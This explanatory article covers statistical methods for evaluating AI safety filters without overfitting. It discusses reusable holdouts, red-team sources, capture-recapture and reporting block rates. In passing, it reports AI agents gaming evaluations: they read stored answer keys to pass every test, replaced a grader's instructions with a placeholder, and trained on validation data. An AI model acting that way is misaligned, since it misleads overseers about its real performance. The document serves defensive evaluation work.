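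Those failures may not be adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. The winning methods might have done just as well on fresh examples from the benchmark they were tuned on, and failed elsewhere because that benchmark covered only one style of attack. Hiding the examples protects against fitting individual test cases, but it doesn't add other styles of attack to the benchmark.

The single-benchmark experiment also shows how tuning on attacks alone rewards a model for refusing everything. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed an average of 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods.

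A limit on side effects helps only if the test that enforces it is precise enough to detect them. In the main experiment, the researchers disqualified a method if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. With 200 instruction-following prompts, only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would count as clear. The scores of all ten winning methods fell on this test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten suggests a real decline. A developer who caps a filter's false positive rate with a small test could run into the same problem, because repeated selection favours versions that raise the rate by amounts the test can't detect.

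Moving up the leaderboard also seems to have brought little safety benefit beyond the middle ranks. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different ranks for two failures, with scores from 1 to 10 and lower scores safer. On deception, methods near the bottom, the 10th percentile, the middle and the top scored 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 7.8, 5.6, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits. Selection could also contribute, since luck accounts for more of the difference between two good methods than between a good one and a bad one. Four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart.

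Chen and colleagues used benchmarks that the agents had not written. If the same model had written the tests, keeping them in a locked account would have given less protection. A new session of the model could not have read the test file, but with the same instructions it might well have written similar examples and trained on those.

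## Can a test set be reused safely?

After many rounds of testing, a developer can still get an accurate score by using new test cases each time or by limiting what each round reveals about the old ones. Using new cases is simpler, but real attacks are too scarce to use only once. Statisticians have therefore designed reusable holdouts, test sets that a developer can query only through a program. The program reveals so little about individual cases that its answers stay accurate even when the developer uses each one to plan the next change. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) recommends such methods for companies that repeatedly test a system on an internal benchmark before release, as many filter developers do.

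### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced the best-known reusable holdout, Thresholdout. The developer has full access to the training set, but only the program can read the holdout set. Each question asks for an average over cases, such as the share that a filter classifies correctly. The program answers as follows:

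1. Calculate the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, to which the program has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, return the training average.
4. If the difference is above it, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

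Suppose a filter is right on 95% of the training cases and 94% of the holdout cases. The program returns 95%, so the developer learns only that the holdout score is close to that. The next version scores 99% on the training cases and 91% on the holdout cases. The program returns about 91.3%, which shows that the apparent improvement came from fitting the training data. If the 4-point threshold had no noise, a developer could work out exact holdout scores by submitting filters whose training and holdout scores differ by slightly more or slightly less than 4 points.

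Modern classifiers often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the difference between the training and test averages could exceed the threshold on nearly every question and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues' proof also works if the program replaces the training average with another estimate. For a filter, the average on a separate validation set would be a sensible choice.

The researchers tested Thresholdout on artificial data that contained nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each, and every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could query the holdout only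 through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak but real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice but don't test the guarantee.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

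The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one entry and any set of outcomes O,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε and δ are small, replacing one entry hardly changes the probability of any outcome.

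This limits overfitting because, when δ is zero, replacing one test case with a new one from the same source before development starts changes the probability that the developer ends up with any particular filter by at most a factor of e^ε. The filter's average accuracy on the test set is therefore at most e^ε times its average accuracy on new cases. If ε is 0.02 and the true accuracy is 90%, the test accuracy will average at most 91.8%.

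Each answer gives up some privacy, and the losses add up. Ten answers with an ε of 0.02 each have a combined ε of at most 0.2, even if every question depends on the earlier answers. Further use of the answers cannot raise this total unless the developer goes back to the test cases.

Privacy requires noise, and small test sets require a lot of it. In a set of 500 cases, one case can change the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. To hide that change with an ε of 0.02, the standard method adds noise that averages 10 points, which makes the answer useless. With 10,000 cases, the noise averages only 0.5 points. Thresholdout uses its privacy budget only when the training average is misleading.

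### How many questions can a holdout answer?

In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n². The limit is much lower for arbitrary questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer more than roughly n² questions if each may depend on earlier answers. Mechanisms based on differential privacy come close to this limit.

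The proof describes an analyst who knows the true distribution and chooses questions so that the answers gradually reveal which cases are in the holdout. The analyst then asks a question for which those cases are unrepresentative. The questions use encryption to hide information from the mechanism, so the proof relies on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No ordinary developer would ask such questions, so n² is a worst-case limit and doesn't predict when a holdout will become unreliable in practice.

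A limit on test set reuse isn't safe if it leaves out the constants in the theorem behind it, because they can be enormous. Suppose a developer wants answers to 100 questions, each accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a Thresholdout budget of ten. The formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 14 million holdout cases. Using a new test set for every question would take about 415 cases per question, or 41,500 in total.

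Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved the worst-case guarantees but found that the improved guarantees still beat separate test sets only when there are many cases and many questions. They also proposed Guess and Check, a method that takes an answer and a margin of error from any procedure, even one with no guarantee of its own, and checks them against a holdout set. If the answer passes, it is released. If it fails, the method answers from the holdout instead, and later answers need wider margins. The margins therefore widen little for an analyst who rarely overfits. In the researchers' tests, Guess and Check improved on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude and beat separate test sets even at modest sample sizes.

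### The Ladder

A developer who only wants to find the best filter doesn't need an accurate score for every attempt. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* uses this to design a leaderboard that reveals less about the test set. The leaderboard stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a fixed margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

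With a margin of 1 point, at most about 100 submissions can raise the published score, however many filters the developer submits. For k submissions and n test examples, the largest possible error grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3). This is far slower growth in k than on a leaderboard that publishes every score, where the error can grow as √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. A new submission has to beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between them. The random-submission attack described earlier gained no more against this version than luck alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases.

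A competitor can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel AI agents could cause the same problem. If five agents each had their own Ladder and pooled what they learned, the developer would need about five times as many cases. A single Ladder for the whole team would avoid this by treating the agents as one competitor.

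### Counting the possible feedback

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) limits the feedback after each submission to one bit, which tells the developer only whether the submission beat the best so far. Counting the possible sequences of answers is enough to prove a guarantee against overfitting.

Suppose an agent can make 50 submissions, a program tests them on 5,000 cases, and the search stops early after seven improvements. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each submission depends only on the program's yes-or-no answers so far, so every possible history of answers leads to one particular filter. In principle, someone could list all these filters before looking at the test set.

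The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat, so only one history is possible at that point. By the seventh improvement, the other six can have occurred at any of the remaining 49 submissions, which gives 13,983,816 possible histories. For the j-th improvement, the number of histories is N_j = C(49, j − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

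For a filter chosen without looking at the n test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is wrong by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of N_j filters is wrong by that much is at most N_j times as large. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error overall and divides it equally among the seven improvements, the margin is

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n), with δ_j = 0.05/7

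The margin is √(ln 280 / 10,000), or 2.4 points, at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. Going from one possible filter to 14 million only doubles the margin because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. The cap on improvements also lowers the margin. Gallego's limit from the previous section, which has no such cap, gives 6.2 points for 50 comparisons on 5,000 cases.

For scores near 100%, a tighter inequality roughly halves the margin. A filter that scores 98% at its seventh improvement has a true score of at least 96.4%. The developer must set the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements before seeing any results, or the count is invalid. The same list of filters can cover both the block rate and the false positive rate if the developer splits the 5% between them. The margin for the block rate then depends on the number of harmful cases, and the margin for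 the false positive rate depends on the number of harmless ones.

### Do agents need detailed scores?

Bertran and colleagues tested the one-bit ladder with research agents based on Claude Opus. Their eight datasets included census records, photographs, text and human preferences between chatbot answers. Each agent repeatedly edited a training script and submitted the resulting model. On all eight datasets, agents given only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents given full scores. On the five classification datasets, the ladder's scores were within 1.9 points of the scores on unseen data, well inside the guaranteed margins.

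The researchers also tested one of the previous section's explanations for the lack of overfitting, that successful methods have short descriptions. They had a model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A new agent received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation data, the first agent's code or any record of its work. The new agent came within 5% of the first agent's score at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record.

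One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default settings could be compressed into a 16-token prompt but not an 8-token one. New agents given an empty prompt did only as well as the first agent had on its first attempt, so the prompts must have contained useful information.

This is good evidence for the explanation but only a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that counting them all gives a margin of about 20 points on 5,000 cases. Most of those prompts would be nonsense, so the true margin is probably much smaller, but how to count only the plausible ones is still an open question.

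In another experiment, the researchers tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. In several tasks, they also made memorising more rewarding by using small validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, and the agents had often trained on the validation examples. New agents given 128-token descriptions of the original agents' strategies failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated scores. They also failed to reproduce the scores at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failed reproduction is a useful warning of overfitting but is sometimes a false alarm.

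A filter developer could run the same check by having a new agent rebuild the filter from a short description and the training data. If the original filter depended on a list of phrases from the test attacks, the rebuilt one should score lower. The check is weaker if the new agent already knows the test cases. Bertran and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised public validation data during its original training. A model that wrote the tests could similarly supply details the description left out.

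### Accepting only real improvements

The one-bit ladder limits how wrong a score can be, but it may still accept a change that doesn't help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter method called REUSE. In each round, an agent proposes up to K changes to a system. REUSE runs each new version on the same holdout as the current one and counts the cases that only the new version gets right (wins) and those that only the current one gets right (losses). If the change makes no real difference, wins and losses are equally likely, as with coin flips. REUSE promotes a new version only if its lead of wins over losses would almost never occur by chance. The agent learns only which version, if any, REUSE promoted, not the scores.

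The developer chooses α, the acceptable chance of even one false promotion in the whole run. REUSE divides this error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of decisions. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

There are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories with p promotions before round t. The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round, and the other factors spread the budget over rounds and promotions so that the total never exceeds α.

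The standard of evidence rises quickly. Suppose α is 5%, K is 8, and REUSE uses half of each δ for the comparison and half for a running estimate of total progress. A version with no losses then needs at least 11 wins in round 1 and at least 48 in round 50 after three promotions.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset about forest cover. In each run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. They did 30 runs at each of two holdout sizes and counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives totals over the 30 runs, calculated from the published averages, along with the final classifier's average true improvement.

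| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 cases | True improvement, 2,000 cases | False promotions, 10,000 cases | True improvement, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (population search) | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of 411 | 6.85 points |
| Best candidate each round | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Equal split of the error budget | 0 of 39 | 2.35 points | 0 of 195 | 6.90 points |
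| REUSE | 0 of 96 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. But promoting the best-scoring candidate each round led to an equally good classifier, so the false promotions did little lasting damage. REUSE still let the developer trust each promotion, and it made the final holdout score less inflated.

Splitting the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions, even though this rule doesn't account for decision histories, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. REUSE did much better than the equal split on 2,000 cases, probably because it allows more error in early rounds, when large improvements are still available. In round 1 of the example above, its error limit is 25 times that of the equal split.

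These results come from one classification task and one small model that chose among standard settings. Sun and colleagues name coding and further training of language models as next steps. A safety filter would be harder because a change can improve the block rate while raising false positives. Sun and colleagues leave controlling several measures at once to future work.

### What the guarantees cover in a self-written test

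Each of these proofs assumes that the holdout cases are drawn independently from a distribution, and each guarantee applies only to that distribution. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark as a fresh sample from the target task distribution. A holdout that the AI system writes itself is a sample from the system's own distribution, so it can only certify performance on that distribution.

The filter in the earlier example blocked 98% of the generator's attacks but only 74.8% of real ones. After seven improvements, the one-bit ladder could still use 5,000 independent attacks from the generator to certify, correctly, that the filter blocks at least 96.4% of such attacks.

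REUSE could also promote a change that makes protection worse, even if it correctly detects an improvement on the test distribution. Suppose a new version raises the block rate from 95% to 98% on the attack families that the generator writes, but lowers it from 45% to 40% on the families that it omits. If the omitted families make up 40% of real attacks, the block rate across all real attacks falls from 75.0% to 74.8%.

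Near-duplicate attacks also weaken the guarantee. If the 5,000 attacks came from 50 templates, as in the earlier example, they would provide only as much information as about 99 independent attacks, and the ladder's margin at the seventh improvement would be about 33 points instead of 4.7.

### What if the filter's author has seen the tests?

The guarantees also require that the test cases influence the author only through the program's answers. An agent that had read all 5,000 cases could submit a filter that lists the harmful ones and score 100% on its first attempt. The formula would still give a margin of 2.4 points, but the true score could be far outside that margin.

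Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a commercial system in which agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed 100% of the tests, although their true success rate was 68%. The system, which automatically improves prompts for tasks such as contract review, now runs agents in sealed environments. It also includes test cases that agents cannot pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence that an agent cheated.

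The system keeps a frozen holdout, a fixed set of cases that the agents proposing changes never see. A coordinating agent runs the tests and raises a warning if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the holdout. Freezing and hiding the cases prevents direct copying but doesn't limit how often the developer checks the results. If the developer changes approach after each warning, the warnings are feedback from the holdout, and their effect can accumulate, as the one-bit count shows.

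A reusable holdout also can't correct a fault in the scoring. In an early prototype, an automated optimiser replaced a grading model's instructions with a placeholder. The grader stopped giving usable ratings, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. These defaults were closer to the human average than the original grader's ratings, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. New test cases from the same source would probably have shown the same false improvement.

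When one model writes both a filter's training data and its tests, the validity of the tests depends on whether the model saw the test cases while writing the training data. Suppose two separate sessions write the two sets, and neither can read the other's files. The training data will reflect the model's habits, but the tests are still new draws from the model's distribution. The filter may score well because the two sets are alike, but it would score just as well on further tests of that kind. The guarantee therefore holds, though it shows little about how well the filter protects against other attacks.

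The guarantee fails if one session writes both the training and test sets, or if a developer includes test attacks the filter missed in the instructions for generating the next round of training data.

### Writing new tests for every round

If a model can easily write good tests, the developer may not need a reusable holdout. The model can write a new test set for each round, after the developer has finished that version of the filter. Nobody can have tuned the filter to tests that did not yet exist, so the ordinary confidence interval applies. Fifty rounds of 500 tests each would require 25,000 tests, far fewer than the 935,405 requests in the SingGuard training data.

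The best of 50 filters will have an inflated score even if each one faced different tests. The developer can correct this by having the model write one more test set and testing only the best filter on it.

The new tests also have to differ in more than their details. If the model fills in the same 50 templates every time, the templates are a reused test set, and the developer may gradually fit the filter to them. The claim would then hold for new versions of those 50 templates but not for other templates the model might write. New tests don't correct the grader's mistakes either, and having people check 25,000 labels would remove much of the saving.

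New tests solve the problem of reuse but still lack the kinds of attacks the generator omits, so all 50 sets could give similar block rates that are far too high. Asking the model for attacks unlike its earlier ones may broaden the tests, but it also changes the distribution of attacks, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

### Why small holdouts remain a problem

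Reusable holdouts are most useful for tests that are hard to replace, such as attacks written by people or collected from real use. These test sets are often small, which weakens the guarantees. The table applies Bertran and colleagues' tighter formula to a filter that scores 98%, with the same limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements.

| Independent cases | Lowest true score, first improvement | Lowest true score, seventh improvement |
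|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 89.4% | 74.2% |

Many working test sets are at the bottom of this range or below it. Wahi's ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each. By the same formula, a perfect score on nine cases at the first attempt would guarantee only that the true score is at least 53%. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case, which is 11 percentage points in a suite of nine.

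REUSE also has a problem with filters that are already good. If the current filter misses 25 of 500 attacks, a new version can get at most 25 wins. In round 50 of the earlier example, a new version needed at least 48 wins, so REUSE would reject even a perfect filter.

A developer with few real attacks can get a stronger result by using them only once. If a finished filter blocks 294 of 300 independent attacks not used in its development, the ordinary 95% interval for its block rate starts at 95.7%. If those attacks had guided 50 submissions through a one-bit ladder, the same score at the seventh improvement would give a lower bound of only 87.6%. So it makes sense to tune the filter on generated tests, which are easy to replace, and save the real attacks for the final test.

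## Where can independent tests come from, and what should a safety claim state?

Real attacks to save for the final test can come from people, other models or live use. Every source shares something with the filter's author, even if only the public literature on jailbreaks. The less they share, the more likely the tests are to include attacks that the filter misses.

### What each source shares, costs and misses

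| Source of tests | What it may share with the filter's author | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family | Much of the same training text, and often the same list of risks | Low | Attacks that few models write |
| Paid attackers and bounties | The developer's choice of questions, rules and rewards | Pay and staff time | Attacks that earn no reward or take too long |
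| Domain experts | The developer's threat model, if the developer briefs them | High pay, security clearances | Tricks of wording from outside their field |
| Real traffic and incident records | The detectors that pick out which attacks staff see | Review time, privacy protection | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Outside evaluators with sealed tests | Public attack techniques and lists of harms | Fees, access, delay | Attacks tailored to this filter, if the tests are fixed |
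| Attack families withheld from training | Everything except the withheld examples | Low | Families the developer has never heard of |
| Attacks collected after the filter was frozen | Depends on who wrote them | Waiting | Attacks that people invent later |

Another model family is the cheapest outside source of tests, so it is worth using, although models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

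Withholding a whole attack family from training shows how well a filter blocks unfamiliar attacks. For example, a developer could train one version of the filter without any translated attacks, then test it on them. If it blocks 98% of other attacks but only 60% of translated ones, the next unfamiliar family might cause a similar drop. Repeating this for each family gives a range of drops, as Fomin's comparison did for datasets. Developers normally train the released filter on every known family, so the range describes the training method better than it describes that filter.

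Attacks collected after the developer froze the filter can't have influenced it. But if the model that wrote the training data also writes the new attacks, they will probably have the same gaps as that data. New attacks written by people are better evidence, especially if those people have used the frozen filter and learned what it blocks.

### People and models as attackers

An early comparison of human and model attackers, though dated, shows what such a comparison has to control for. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to make a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also generated the attacks, and a smaller version of it graded the replies, so all three roles used the same model family.

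The researchers first had Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of the resulting half a million questions, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker with a reward for offensive replies. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty for drifting from Gopher's original style, the attacker wrote questions about as difficult and varied as 2,598 questions written by paid human attackers.

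The human and model-written questions still differed in tone. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the trained attackers' questions and 2.3% of the untrained attacker's. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and models find different failures and complement each other. That is plausible, but a difference in tone is only indirect evidence, and a direct test would compare the failures that each found.

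The comparison was also uneven because the trained attackers learned from the chatbot's replies, while the human questions came from an existing dataset whose writers could not adapt to this chatbot. The grader had learned from the same dataset, so it may have been more accurate on replies to the human questions than on replies to Gopher's questions.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that a model could write an evaluation in minutes, while people took days or months. It warns that such tests can inherit the model's social biases and invented facts. It also describes the surprising finding that people judged AI models to be more harmless when other models, rather than people, had done the red teaming during training. This result concerns training, so it doesn't show that model-written tests reveal more failures.

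Both results come from models far weaker than today's. Automated attackers have improved a lot since then, and UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers is one example. A fair comparison now would have people and models attack the same frozen filter with the same feedback and similar budgets, and the graders wouldn't know who wrote each attack.

Attacks written by people aren't guaranteed to be good either. According to Anthropic, results from paid crowdworkers vary with their creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws. A bounty rewards those qualities more directly, but it also encourages people to do whatever earns the reward. Anthropic found that participants learned to satisfy its grading rubric.

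### Experts and real use

Domain experts know which details would help someone cause harm, so they can write realistic requests and grade the answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, recommends involving them from designing a test to interpreting its results. But a virologist may know nothing about using ciphers or role-play to get past a filter, so a team that also includes skilled jailbreakers will cover more.

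Real attacks can take forms that no list of prompts contains. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Zhang and colleagues write that the model carried out most of the operation itself, and that criminal groups and hacktivists have since run similar campaigns. A record of such an incident contains a long sequence of steps, many of which might look harmless alone, and a test set of single requests can't reproduce that sequence.

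However, developers only learn about the attacks that someone or something detects. If the detectors miss the same attacks as the filter, the incident records will omit them. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations helps, and so do reports from outsiders. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers severe risks. Its examples of monitoring after release include anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and watching public forums for patterns of misuse.

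Developers can easily skip real data when a model offers to write the tests. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) introduces an Anthropic tool with one command that has Claude build an evaluation for an application and another that has it improve the application against that evaluation. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes trying the tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude proposed several possible failures and asked the testers to choose one before they had read any of the conversations, so they could not tell whether the failure it recommended, about when to transfer a call, was a real problem. Husain recommends reading the data first, which also makes sense for a safety filter.

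### Outside evaluators and fixed tests

*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index combines four public benchmarks with a new set of tests that use common adversarial techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals.

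An outsider wrote the new tests, which removes one important link with the developers but not all of them. Industry partners, including the model developers NVIDIA and Microsoft, identified the harms of most concern. The first version also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

A fixed list of attacks can't adapt to the filter, whoever wrote it. If a filter blocks 490 of an outsider's 500 attacks, the 98% block rate applies to attackers who try once with a known technique. To learn how well the filter stops more persistent attackers, the evaluator has to let people or automated attackers see its responses and adjust their attacks.

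Fixed lists are still useful for comparing systems, but only if the test conditions match. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models itself without safety classifiers. A difference in results between the two groups may therefore come from filters on the proprietary models.

Using a sealed test can reveal it to the developer, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every prompt. The EU code therefore forbids companies that sign it from storing, analysing or training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

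Publishing the tests would be riskier still. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, points out that developers can use published tests to generate synthetic training data. The filter's training set would then contain examples that closely resemble the tests, even if an outsider wrote those tests. The guidance suggests withholding a large proportion of each test set, and says evaluators are still debating how much.

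Separate organisations can also produce tests that measure nearly the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The study compared models' overall tendencies, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks omit the same attacks.

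### How to check independence

Institutions usually define independence by money and control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The EU code has a similar definition. These rules reduce the incentive to report a flattering result. But an evaluator with no financial ties could still use the model that produced the filter's training data to write its attacks.

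A developer can look for these links by asking both sides which models, instructions, risk lists and starting examples they used, and who labelled the results. Searching the training data for near-copies of the tests may reveal a common source that neither side knew about. The developer can then use the crossed comparison described earlier to check whether each filter does unusually well on tests from its own source.

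Capture-recapture is another check, and it also estimates how many failures nobody has found. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 ways past a filter, another team working separately finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found two thirds of those as well, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60. In general,

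estimated total = (first team's failures × second team's failures) / failures in common

About 10 failures would then remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough, since a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the total number of failures from 50, the number already found, to about 70.

If both teams tend to find the same failures, the estimate of 60 is too low. Suppose there are 100 failures. The first team found 40% of them and the second found 30%, so independent teams would have about 12 in common (0.4 × 0.3 × 100). An overlap of 20 would mean that the teams were searching in similar places. This is the positive covariance from the discussion of hidden failures, but between two teams instead of a filter and a test writer. The counts alone can't distinguish this case from one with 60 failures and two independent teams.

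The worst case is a group of failures that neither team could find. If the filter had another 40 failures in Hausa and neither team tested it in Hausa, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams divided the work. If one tested ciphers and the other role-play, they might have only 5 failures in common, and the formula would then give 240.

A third source of failures, such as live use, can show that the two teams' estimate of 60 is too low. Suppose live use reveals 25 failures, of which only 10 are among the 50 the teams already found. If the total were 60, about 21 of the 25 should have been known (25 × 50/60). Combining the teams' failures into one sample and using the live failures as a second gives a new estimate of 125 (50 × 25/10). Even that may be too low if people in live use favour the same well-known attacks as the teams.

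The method works only if both teams attack the same version of the filter and don't share findings until the end. They also have to agree in advance on what counts as one failure. If every wording counted separately, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be enormous. Counting attack methods, such as a particular cipher combined with a particular disguise, makes more sense. The count still doesn't measure risk, since one of the ten undiscovered failures could be a universal jailbreak.

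### What a safety claim should state

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

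A safety claim should begin with what the filter is meant to do. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state a requirement for their safeguards, along with the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. The claim should then give the facts a reader needs to interpret the filter's test score.

Suppose a company wants its filter to stop people without specialist training from getting help with cyberattacks. It could report the following:

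- One model wrote the training data and the tests used for tuning. An outside team wrote the final tests from its own list of attacks, and two security experts labelled them without seeing the filter's verdicts.
- The developer looked at scores on the tuning tests 50 times. It ran the final tests once, after freezing the filter and its threshold.
- At that threshold, the filter blocked 10 of 2,000 harmless requests, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.3% to 0.9%).
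- On the final tests, it blocked 270 of 300 attacks, divided as follows.

| Attack family | Blocked | Block rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 118 of 120 | 98.3% | 94.1% to 99.5% |
| Role-play | 87 of 90 | 96.7% | 90.7% to 98.9% |
| Translation | 43 of 50 | 86.0% | 73.8% to 93.0% |
| Ciphers | 22 of 40 | 55.0% | 39.8% to 69.3% |
| All attacks | 270 of 300 | 90.0% | 86.1% to 92.9% |

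The overall rate is 90%, but anyone who knows how to use a cipher can get past the filter nearly half the time. The intervals assume that the attacks are independent, so they should be wider if some attacks are near-duplicates. The developer should also choose the families before seeing the results, because someone who divides the tests in enough ways will find a group with an unusually good or bad score.

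Official guidance supports most of these items. On authorship, the AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, describe the test data and give its creation date. If a model graded the answers, they should give its version and instructions and say how far people checked its grades. A full description of the data would also name any model that wrote it. The EU code requires a company to explain its choice of outside evaluators, or justify having none.

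Neither document calls for a count of how many times the developer has already consulted a test. AAIMES Network warns that developers can optimise for known tests, and the EU code restricts training on evaluators' test runs, but neither prevents a developer from tuning a filter to the scores. The count should therefore include every time a person or an AI agent looks at the results in a way that could affect a later decision. An automatic log would be more reliable than memory.

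The AAIMES Network asks for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation, but not for results by attack family. In its example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The EU code requires all results that matter for understanding the risks, plus at least five random examples from each evaluation, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. Five examples show a reader what the tests look like, but they are a weak check on the labels. If 10% of the labels were wrong, all five examples would still be correct 59% of the time.

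The claim also needs to include the false positive rate. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* counts unnecessary refusals as failures, along with harmful answers. The block rate and the false positive rate have to be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could report the block rate at a strict setting and the false positive rate at a lenient one, a combination no user would get.

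Both AAIMES Network and Frontier Model Forum recommend keeping part of a test set hidden for the final result. A developer can still overuse hidden tests, so the claim also has to state that the developer ran the final tests only once. If the company in the example retrains its filter to handle ciphers, the table will describe the old version, and the new version will need new tests.

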